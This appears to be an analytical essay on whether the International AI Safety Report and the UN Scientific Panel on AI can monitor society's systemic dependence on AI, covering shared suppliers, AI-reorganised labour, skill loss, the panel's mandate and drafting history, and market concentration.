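# International scientific assessments of AI as monitors of society's dependence on AI

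## What systemic dependence on AI is and what monitoring it requires

General-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, has spread faster than electricity or the internet did. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Companies and public services now use general-purpose AI for parts of their daily work. Dependence on AI is systemic when so many institutions or people rely on it, often from the same few suppliers, that its loss or failure would harm society as a whole.

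Two international bodies review the science of AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim edition appeared in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

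The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, is a 40-member body that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. It published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its next annual report is meant to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

Dependence on AI can build for years before anything fails. A government that wants to know how dependent its society has become would naturally turn to these two assessments, but reviewing research on dependence is a different job from tracking it as it develops.

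### Three forms of dependence

The test of dependence on AI is what happens when the AI is no longer available. Heavy use alone is not dependence, since an office where everyone drafts letters with a chatbot can go back to typing them. Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms supply most of a market, is also distinct from dependence, because a few firms can dominate the supply of something people could easily do without.

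Suppose a hospital group keeps patient records, sorts arriving emergency patients (triage) and bills insurers with software that all runs on one AI model. If the model stops responding, all three services stop. The model is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops many otherwise separate services at once. Sending patients to a nearby hospital may not help, because that hospital, the ambulance dispatcher and the insurer may have bought products that run on the same model.

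The group no longer has enough staff to go back to paper. Since installing the software, it has let most of its billing clerks go, left triage posts unfilled and taken on as many patients as the software could process. The remaining nurses have not triaged patients without a suggested ranking in two years, so they are slower at it than they were and make more mistakes.

That morning illustrates all three forms of systemic dependence: many institutions relying on the same supplier, an economy (here, on a small scale, a hospital) reorganised around AI labour, and people losing the skill to work without it.

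The first edition of the Safety Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), warned that growing dependence on a few AI systems across critical sectors brings systemic risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), finance, healthcare and cybersecurity build on the same dominant models, so one bug or bias could cause failures in all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues add that switching developers may not remove the problem, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses.

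*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, distinguishes two ways that failures can reach many services. In a common-mode failure, one weakness affects several services under the same conditions, for example when a model stops working and both records and billing fail. In propagation, the failure of one service causes another to fail, for example when a hospital that cannot bill runs short of cash and stops paying its laundry. Several services failing on the same day does not by itself show propagation. Anticipating common-mode failures requires a register of who uses which model, while anticipating propagation requires a map of which services need which others.

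Sharing a supplier does not always create a single point of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, classes reliance on a handful of model providers as one, but notes that most application developers keep a running backup with a different provider, and that each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways. These safeguards protect against an outage at one company, but less so if both providers rent the same data centre, or if everyone's backup traffic reaches the second provider within the same ten minutes.

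The usual comparison for an economy reorganised around AI labour is electricity. The UN Panel recounts that factories had electric power for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. The Panel draws a lesson about benefits from this history, but the redesign also made the switch hard to reverse, since a factory laid out for electric motors could not quickly return to steam.

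*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that replacing people with AI could weaken this incentive even if no AI system seeks power. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to replace people, and as they grow richer from it, they can press governments and the public to accept more of it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs.

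*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair for the later stages of these scenarios but weaker for the early ones, because a hospital can replace its billing clerks with software that already exists.

Loss of skill has been measured the most directly, though not often. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it. They call research in this area nascent, and one study of one task is not enough to support a claim about society. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links this effect on individuals to institutions, suggesting that in the long term medical departments may restructure their workflows around AI and reduce human oversight, while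 several organisations buy the same system.

The three forms of dependence make each other worse. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the damage from a disruption depends on the functions it affects, how long it lasts and what alternatives remain. Shared suppliers largely determine how much stops at once, while missing staff and lost skill determine how long the disruption lasts, because they remove the alternatives. A hospital may be able to switch suppliers in days or weeks, but hiring takes months and training a nurse takes years.

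### Why nobody sees the whole

A country can come to depend on three AI companies without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital's purchasing officer compares products on price and accuracy and picks a good one. An ambulance service does the same a year later, and so does an insurer. Each choice may be sensible, and none of the buyers has any reason to ask what the others bought.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how, when many British financial firms build on the same few outside models, they acquire a shared dependency that no single firm can see on its own or fix through its own controls. The Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, has identified this concentration as one way AI could pose systemic risk.

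Regulators also have trouble seeing how much depends on a single model, because each oversees only one sector. A health regulator looks at hospitals and a banking supervisor at banks, even when both sectors depend on the same model. Bengio and colleagues point out that when many sectors use one model, developers, regulators and policymakers all find it hard to track everything that the model supports. The UN Panel adds that when users can download a model and run it on their own machines, even its producer may be unable to see how they use it.

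Users of an AI model also depend on the layers below it, such as data centres. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that SpaceX was renting one of its data centres to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's own AI business sells a competing chatbot, Grok. A hospital that signs contracts with two rival AI companies to spread its risk could therefore depend on a single data-centre owner without knowing it.

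On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within the same few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely hit all three at once. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) collects the companies' separate explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, though its status page later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI confirmed that an outage at its Memphis computing centre had disrupted some Grok services for about three and a half hours, and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected.

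Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause or shown that the rental arrangement played any part. Service came back the same day, so the episode is weak evidence of how deeply society depends on AI. It is better evidence of how little outsiders can see, because they could not tell from public information whether the failures shared a cause or happened together by chance.

### A review article and a heart monitor

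A scientific assessment is a structured expert review, issued at intervals, that synthesises existing research for policymakers. Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of the same indicators by a fixed method, often enough to detect change while there is still time to act.

Medicine uses both assessment and monitoring. A review article on heart disease weighs the published studies and sets out which treatments work, and a cardiologist may rely on it for years. A bedside monitor records a few simple quantities without explaining them, and sounds an alarm within seconds if the patient's heart rhythm changes. The article can't be used to watch a patient, and a doctor couldn't choose a drug from the monitor alone. The monitor also depends on research of the kind that review articles gather, which established which rhythms are dangerous.

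There is at least one everyday example of bedside monitoring for AI. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the internet measurement company Ookla analysed 471 days of American user complaints about AI and cloud services. For each service, Ookla counted the days on which complaints exceeded ten times that service's median. The total across four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

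The comparison is possible because the rule is simple and stayed the same throughout. Its flaw is that the median covers the whole period, so a service that gained many users will cross the threshold more easily at the end than at the beginning. The count also records interruptions that people noticed, but not whether any of them had another way to get the work done, which is what matters for measuring dependence.

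The UN Panel uses a similar-sounding term, "continuous measurement", for tracking how an AI system behaves after release, with real users and real tasks. Monitoring dependence would instead mean tracking the hospitals, firms and workers that use the system, because they can lose the ability to manage without it even while it performs perfectly. The Panel concedes that existing evidence on how individual uses of AI add up to effects on society gives snapshots but "not the cumulative trajectory".

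Dependence on AI may not grow steadily, so a series of snapshots may not be enough to monitor it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a non-linear path, on which small disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Monitoring that counted only catastrophes would miss this accumulation.

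### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act before the evidence on AI is clear, they may entrench measures that are useless or even harmful, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. The UN Panel has adopted the term but emphasizes the risk of delay, warning that the evidence may come too late for the decisions that needed it.

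Dependence makes the dilemma worse, because remedies become harder to carry out the longer a government waits. Suppose a government considers a rule that every hospital must be able to run triage for a day without AI. Hospitals can comply with little effort while experienced nurses are still on the wards, but at that stage nobody can show that the rule is needed. Ten years later the need may be clear, but complying may require retraining the whole department.

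Acting early could still be a mistake. Hospitals depend completely on electricity, and they dealt with that by installing backup generators rather than keeping oil lamps and staff who could work by them. A duty to preserve old skills might prove as unnecessary as keeping those lamps would have been. Monitoring lets a government hold off for now and still change its mind while the easy options exist, though it does not settle whether such a duty is needed.

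### Six requirements

A body that monitors society's dependence on AI needs a mandate to do so and access to current data. It has to cover the right subjects, measure them in comparable ways over time, publish its findings early enough to act on, and have a way for those findings to lead to a response.

Monitoring systemic dependence on AI requires a mandate because no one is otherwise responsible for it. Hospitals do not track what AI banks buy, and a research group that studies the question by choice can stop when its interests or funding change. A mandate also gives a body some standing when it asks companies and ministries for information they would rather not share.

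Monitoring has to cover all three forms of dependence. Someone who counted only suppliers would have rated the hospital group as safer when it signed with a second AI company, and would have missed the empty triage posts.

Identifying a trend requires comparable measurements. If one edition of a report uses a survey of workers and the next uses company payrolls, the difference between their figures may come entirely from the change of method. Scientific methods for monitoring dependence are limited so far. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 identified the lack of any established method for modelling the impact of single points of failure as a key evidence gap. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that empirical methods to detect or measure how individual losses of autonomy add up across society were also lacking. A monitor would probably have to start with simpler indicators,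 such as the share of hospitals that can complete a day's triage without AI, and keep the definition unchanged for years.

Monitors need fresh data because the published literature lags behind use and so describes older models and earlier users. Much of what a monitor would want to know also never enters the literature. For example, AI developers know a good deal about which customers use which model, and data-centre owners know which developers rent from them.

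How quickly a body must publish depends on the form of dependence. A yearly test may be enough for clinical skill, which fades over months, but a single rental contract can suddenly create an overlap between suppliers. In either case, the body must publish its finding before the decision it bears on. The hospital needs the finding before it renews the software contract and before the last clerks leave.

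Finally, monitoring requires someone responsible for acting on its warnings. Neither international body can fill that role alone, because the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and the UN Panel is meant to inform policy choices without recommending one. That restraint probably helps both keep the cooperation of governments that disagree about AI, but it leaves the response to others. British finance has a partial means of responding in its Critical Third Parties regime, a set of rules for outside suppliers on which many financial firms rely. *The AI Resilience Gap* anticipates that the authorities will designate major AI and cloud providers under the regime, and an official would then have to deal with warnings about them.

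## Giving a body the mandate: the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report is required to monitor society's dependence on AI. The governments behind them asked for reviews of research and let the experts choose much of what to review, so the experts may report on dependence or stop reporting on it without breaking any rule.

The UN Panel has the more formal mandate. It comes from resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly of all 193 UN member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The British government commissioned the Safety Report, which was announced at the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

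### What the General Assembly asked for

The main clause of the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), tasks the Panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel can therefore compare published studies of, for example, how hospitals cope when their software fails, but it has no instruction to survey the hospitals itself. In June 2026 the European Union told the Panel's co-chairs in its *EU Statement* (2026) that their mandate did not extend to original research, and asked which gaps in the existing evidence mattered most.

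The word "analysing" gives the Panel a little latitude. If several countries published figures on how many hospitals can run triage without AI, the Panel could combine them into one international figure and update it each year. Without such figures, it could only point out that they are missing.

The Panel must produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report a year. It may add thematic briefs (short reports on one subject) whenever it thinks them necessary. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. They could use these updates to raise an alarm, but the resolution sets no minimum number, and the updates are about the Panel's work rather than the state of AI.

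The 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, the first three-year term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, which is long enough for about three annual reports. The next 40 members are not required to keep measuring the same things.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 19 women and 21 men from universities, companies, civil society and technical organisations. The resolution bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

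The limit on nationality stops any one country from dominating the Panel, but it also restricts how many members can come from the United States, where several of the largest AI developers are based. The Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact* identifies the two Americans as a computing professor in Minnesota and a retired linguistics expert from Colorado. They are unlikely to know which hospitals use which company's model, though a member who worked for one of the companies would have an obvious conflict of interest.

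Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them. If the Panel reported that a country relied too heavily on one company, readers would want to know whether any member had ties to that company or a rival. The EU asked the co-chairs how they manage such conflicts in practice, given that many members have links to large technology companies, AI developers or national research institutes. A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report still left open how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

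The Panel has to write its own rules of procedure. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, explains that a plenary of member states decides the rules for the comparable panels on climate change and biodiversity. It describes writing the rules as a burden, since the Panel must invent its methods while it writes its reports. This is also an opportunity for monitoring, because the Panel could decide by itself to publish the same few indicators every year, without first persuading a plenary.

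The Panel is not allowed to examine military AI. During the negotiations, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that this limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. Civilian and military users can also depend on the same supplier. For example, a hospital and an air force may rent computing power from the same company. If a shortage led the company to serve the air force first, the Panel could study the hospital's loss but might have to leave out the reason for it.

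The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General must support it "within existing resources and mandates", and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary donations, which must be public. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN agencies for telecommunications (ITU) and for education, science and culture (UNESCO). According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

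That may be enough for reviewing literature, which mostly takes the members' time. But a survey of several thousand hospitals costs money every year, and a donor who pays for the first round may not pay for the fourth. If the donor were an AI company, the Panel might also be measuring dependence on its own funder.

The Panel's mandate could also be short. The Assembly may decide whether to continue it during a review due in 2027, at its eighty-second session, well before the first members' terms end. Yearly measurements become more useful the longer they run, so this uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before starting a series with the Panel.

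### What the resolution leaves out

The resolution does not require the Panel to monitor anything. It gives the Panel no power to request data, sets no indicators for it to track and does not mention dependence on AI.

Of these omissions, the lack of any power to obtain data would probably hinder a monitor most. To find out which of a country's hospitals use the same model, for example, the Panel would need the developer's customer list or any purchasing records the health ministry has, but neither has to hand them over. The Panel may "consult informally with external experts", so it can ask, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline.

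The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can at least name companies. Its *Preliminary Report* includes a notice that information about specific companies does not imply official endorsement, which would be unnecessary if the Panel could not mention them.

Leaving indicators out of the mandate lets the Panel adopt better ones as the science improves. Diplomats in 2025 could easily have picked measures that the next generation of AI would make useless. But the Panel can also change its indicators every year, which would make the results impossible to compare over time.

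The clause closest to a request for monitoring encourages UN agencies to carry out research and mapping and to report on "progress and challenges in this field". The field is international cooperation on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and computing power to use AI, so the reports would mostly record where people have too little AI. They could still be relevant to dependence, because a country with its own engineers and data centres has more alternatives when a foreign supplier fails. However, the Panel's only role in this work is to offer contributions that the agencies may consider.

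### Whether "impacts" is enough

A defender of the mandate could reply that the Assembly did not need to mention dependence. If hospitals can no longer work without AI, that is an impact of AI, and the Panel's job is to assess impacts. The Panel can also issue a thematic brief on any subject it considers necessary, without asking a government first.

The advisory body to the UN Secretary-General that proposed the Panel regarded dependence as part of the subject. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists "technological dependency" among the economic risks of AI, alongside concentration of power and the stability of financial systems and critical infrastructure. Some governments might welcome work on dependence. The G77, a large coalition of developing countries, hopes in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that the Panel's guidance will help them foster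 "technological autonomy".

This reading is right about the Panel's freedom. A brief on hospitals that share a model would fall within the mandate, but so would briefs on hundreds of other subjects, and governments have their own priorities. The European Union suggested nine subjects in June 2026, including children, the environment, cybersecurity and the labour market. Neither dependence nor market concentration was on its list, though a brief on education or labour could touch on lost skills and replaced staff. China has asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The Panel may well choose other subjects over dependence, which looks least urgent while AI systems are working.

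Monitoring dependence would take more than one good brief. The Panel would have to publish one every year using the same method, even when the figures had hardly changed and its members would rather write about something new. The resolution allows these repeat briefs but does not require them.

The UN promises more in its publicity than in the resolution. In its FAQ, it calls the Panel an "early-warning system and evidence engine" that will help policymakers anticipate risks rather than react to them. The General Assembly did not adopt those words, although a paper written near the start of the negotiations mentioned early warning.

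### How early warning dropped out

The advisory body wanted the Panel to publish more often than it is now required to. In 2024 it recommended an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks. It did not necessarily expect the Panel to do its own research, but it wanted more information to flow from AI companies to the rest of the world.

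The advisory body was cautious about monitoring. It reported feedback that "harder" functions such as monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. Monitoring here appears to mean checking whether states and companies follow rules. Counting the hospitals that can work without AI is far less intrusive and needs no treaty, so the passage is a weak argument against monitoring dependence. Elsewhere the report calls for mechanisms to "continuously evaluate AI's impact on labour markets and society", but it does not assign this task to the Panel.

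In May 2024 the advisory body asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm. Dependence on AI was already missing from this list, even though the body based the questions on the same catalogue of risks that includes technological dependency. The closest harm listed was inequality arising from control and ownership of the technology.

In September 2024, member states agreed to create the Panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The Panel is to produce "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" that draw on existing initiatives and research networks, according to the compact's text as reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the details.

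The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarized the first consultations on 28 February and proposed that the Panel "conduct horizon scanning" and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, member states discussed the paper on 14 March, and the zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, followed on 19 March.

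The zero draft contained neither function. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, quoted the draft paragraph by paragraph in its comments (ICC 2025). The draft's closest phrase is a request for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". Early warning had therefore been dropped before governments began to negotiate line by line, and the drafts do not include a reason. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the proposed warnings concerned technologies. A warning that a new model could write dangerous software would have fitted the clause better than a warning that hospitals had laid off their billing clerks.

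ICC wanted the text to make clear that the Panel would only collate other bodies' findings and do no new research. The next draft did limit the Panel to existing research, but the timing alone does not show that ICC caused this.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted the resolution to specify more. They proposed four standing working groups, each of which would publish a report and an update six months later. One group would have covered AI's effects on the economy and society, including systemic risks, and another could have identified trends in adoption and use. They also proposed an industry council that would meet at least three times a year, because they thought companies might share information more readily at regular intervals.

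Their proposal would have given a monitor fixed subjects, a fixed schedule and a way to hear from companies, but no set indicators. The final resolution lets the Panel form working groups "as needed" and does not specify their subjects.

CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, tracked the drafts of the resolution. Its *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes revision 1, of 15 May, in which the Panel was to issue timely and responsive assessments, including an annual report. The Panel would also have reported twice a year to a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that could give the Panel input. An independent committee would have appointed the Panel's members.

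Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 4 June, removed the plenary and the appointment committee. It reduced the two yearly reports on the Panel's work to a single update and dropped the words "timely and responsive". The annual report had been one of several outputs, but under the new wording the Panel's assessments consisted of that report, with briefs included. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the draft also made the report non-prescriptive. The zero draft had provided for working groups and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but Revision 2 had no working groups and only encouraged disclosure.

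Global Partners Digital called revision 2 a clear regression, mainly because it gave governments more control over appointments and other participants less of a voice. The G77 and China would not support the draft either, because they wanted more help for developing countries.

Three weeks after revision 2, revision 3 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* reversed several of the cuts. It allowed up to two updates a year, required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and brought back working groups. It also limited each nationality to two members. Revision 4 replaced the nationality limit with one on affiliation, and the final text applies both.

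Much of what the resolution gained after revision 2 had therefore been in earlier drafts. But while revision 2 had called for a review of the Panel in 2027, revision 3 let the Assembly decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference at all.

The changes after revision 2 probably made the Panel more trustworthy, which any monitor needs to be, but they did not help settle what it should measure or how often.

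### The vote on the members

Consensus broke down when the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list of 40 passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

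The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press reported that she also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and called the UN's way of choosing members "nontransparent".

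The complaint about regulation does not fit the Panel well, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and may not even recommend a policy. The complaint about selection is stronger. Guterres had to publish the criteria for applicants, but the resolution did not require him to explain why he chose one candidate over another. Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in one Russian expert's links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

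The Panel's supporters answered mainly by defending its purpose. Uruguay, for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and credited Guterres with trying to represent all regions. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Spain's prime minister returned to this theme in April, adding that even the makers of the most powerful models do not believe the market can govern AI by itself (La Moncloa, *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026).

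Other supporters attached conditions. The EU and its partners told the Panel's members that its legitimacy would depend on scientific excellence and independence. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Publishing them would also help the Panel monitor dependence on AI, because outsiders could check whether its method had changed from one year to the next.

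The vote did not change the Panel's mandate, but it may affect what the Panel can find out. The Panel cannot demand data, so it relies on voluntary cooperation. The US government, which is best placed to encourage American AI companies to cooperate, has rejected the Panel as constituted. The companies can still answer the Panel's questions, but they are under less pressure to do so than if Washington supported the work.

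### The Safety Report's looser mandate

The British government, which commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, says the report is meant to provide an up-to-date, science-based understanding of the safety of advanced AI. That purpose is narrower than the Panel's mandate, which covers the opportunities and impacts of AI in general. The report can still cover society's dependence on AI when that dependence creates a risk, as the interim edition did.

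Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, provides the report's secretariat. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* divides the work between the secretariat and the Chair. The secretariat advises on the choice of writers and recruits them, but the Chair has the final say on who they are. The secretariat also works with governments to form an Expert Advisory Panel, collects its comments on the text and coordinates the resulting edits. If a dispute arises, the Chair and the secretariat try to reach a consensus.

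Countries and international organisations nominate the advisers, who can criticise a draft, but the writers have full discretion over what the report says. If a government disliked a finding about dependence on its leading AI company, it could object through its adviser, and the writers could still publish the finding.

In 2026, the United States reportedly withheld its support from the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report. The edition still came out because no government has a veto, but it may have less influence over American policy without US support.

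The writers' discretion helps protect individual findings, but it does less to keep a series of measurements going from one edition of the International AI Safety Report to the next. The report's scope changed between 2025 and 2026, and its mandate doesn't list subjects that every edition must cover. The mandate also gives the writers no power to demand information. The project relies heavily on the British government, which could withdraw the secretariat without a vote in any international assembly, whereas the UN Panel's future depends on a collective decision by member states.

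The two bodies could divide the work. In 2024 the advisory body that proposed the Panel recommended that the Panel build on the scientific report Britain had commissioned. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so they can coordinate easily, but they are less of a check on each other than they would be under separate leaders. If both left out dependence, no other international assessment would have a duty to cover it.

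The two mandates compare as follows.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Bletchley summit, November 2023, and a British commission |
| Task | Synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Explain the science of advanced AI safety |
| Limits on subject | No military AI | Safety of advanced AI |
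| Output | One report a year; thematic briefs if the Panel wants them | Full editions, with short Key Updates in between |
| Choice of experts | Secretary-General recommends 40 members; General Assembly appoints them for three years | Chair has the final say on the writers |
| Role of governments | Hear up to two updates a year; do not approve findings | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts; no veto |
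| Support | UN secretariat within existing resources; voluntary donations | British government secretariat |
| Position of the United States | Voted against the members in February 2026 | Reportedly withheld support from the 2026 edition |
| Future | General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue it | Depends largely on continued British support |
| Power to request data | None | None |
| Duty to monitor dependence on AI | None; may choose to study it | None; may choose to study it |

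## Covering market concentration and single points of failure

The first two editions of the Safety Report, in 2024 and January 2025, each had a section covering both market concentration and single points of failure. The February 2026 edition keeps a short passage on single points of failure but has no section on concentration. The UN Panel covers concentration but does not discuss what happens when many services fail at once. Neither the report nor the panel measures how much would stop working if one supplier failed.

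### Why a few firms supply most of the market

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 gives the fullest account, starting with the cost of entry. By then, a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, mainly for computing power, skilled staff and data. The report reproduces estimates of training costs that rise from $930 for the first Transformer in 2017 (the design behind most current models) to $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Companies that already run large online platforms also own much of the data, so a newcomer has to buy what these rivals collect in the normal course of business.

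Size brings further advantages, starting with economies of scale. A developer pays most of its costs before it has any customers, and each extra query costs little. A model that cost $200 million works out at $200 per user for a firm with a million users, but $2 per user for a firm with 100 million. There is also a network effect, because users generate data that the firm can train on to improve the product and attract more users.

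Governments cannot easily counter market concentration by backing smaller firms, because a small firm that does well becomes an attractive purchase for a large one.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report's main figure for concentration is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 67% of cloud computing services. This is only a rough guide to AI because it covers all cloud computing, including film streaming and payroll. The report also concluded that the interim edition's finding of high concentration still held, and it cited new research suggesting that dependence on large companies for chips, models and storage was rising. The 67% figure can't show such a rise because it covers a single year.

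Some later evidence points the other way. Bengio and colleagues describe how distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, lets developers with modest budgets produce capable models. One such model reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune, excluding its initial training. But distillation requires a larger model, so it widens the choice of suppliers without replacing the leading firms.

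### How one flaw could reach many sectors

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, finance, healthcare and cybersecurity depend on one another, share dominant AI models, and increasingly use AI to make decisions, detect threats and allocate resources. In one scenario, a security flaw in a dominant model exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated attacks. Even if a bank and a hospital have bought different products, an attacker who has learned to trick the model underlying both can try the same trick on each. If their security software also runs on that model, it may miss the attack because it has the same flaw.

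The paper notes that one model could influence decisions across many organisations, sometimes without anyone intending it. A flaw in such a model can affect all of them without causing an outage. For example, a model that underestimated the seriousness of chest pain in women would do so in every hospital that used it, and counting outages would not reveal the error.

The section offers scenarios and argument rather than a documented case of one model failing across several sectors. It explains that researchers had no established way to model the impact of such a failure, were still gathering data on where the weak points lie, and had only a few methods for measuring the reliability of AI systems, which hardly anyone used.

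The remedies they list are technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, all of which cost money and add complexity. These measures are mainly meant to make each model fail less often. They would do little to reduce the number of services that stop when a model does fail.

### What the 2026 edition left out

The January 2025 Safety Report had six sections on systemic risks: the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. A year later it had two, one on the labour market and a new one on human autonomy.

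Bengio and colleagues say that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to concentrate on the questions that scientists understand least, and to complement bodies that look at AI's broader effects, including the UN Panel. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the earlier edition covered and this one does not, but it does not mention market concentration. In a foreword, an Indian government minister lists "concentration of power" among the subjects that the new edition reviews, although no section has that title.

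A report on frontier AI could reasonably leave out market concentration, because the risk depends more on who has adopted a model than on what it can do. If every hospital uses the same model, that model is a single point of failure whether it is mediocre or excellent.

But the same could be said of jobs, which stayed in the report. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and dependence on a few suppliers fits that definition at least as well as unemployment does. It also meets their criterion that evidence be thin, since the previous edition found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure.

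The subject moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing them, where it is one of ten challenges for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues describe how a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, support applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. A fault in one model can reach every application built on it, and repairing it is awkward because changing the model disrupts the services that rely on it. They add that wider adoption during the previous year had created more potential points of failure, but they do not estimate how many.

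Bengio and colleagues also discuss correlated failure in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents that share a model or the same tools may all fail in the same way. For example, a hospital might have one agent order medicines and another check the orders. If both run on the same model, the checker may accept the mistakes that the first agent tends to make. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of such failures in real use is still limited.

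Some figures on concentration still appear, but as evidence for other arguments. Bengio and colleagues note that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, to explain why independent scientists cannot repeat the developers' work. They also cite an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. This estimate is relevant to dependence, but they use it to show that a chip shortage need not stop the largest companies from training bigger models.

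### Whether dividing the work made sense

The UN Panel covers AI's effects on society more broadly than the Safety Report does, and Bengio helps lead both. Because the two bodies share experts and have little reason to duplicate each other's work, it was reasonable to expect the Panel to cover what the Safety Report dropped. Five months later, the Panel did publish several pages on concentration.

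The handover was still risky. The Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, and the Panel had no members until February 2026, so nobody could guarantee what its members would study. They ended up covering only half of the old section.

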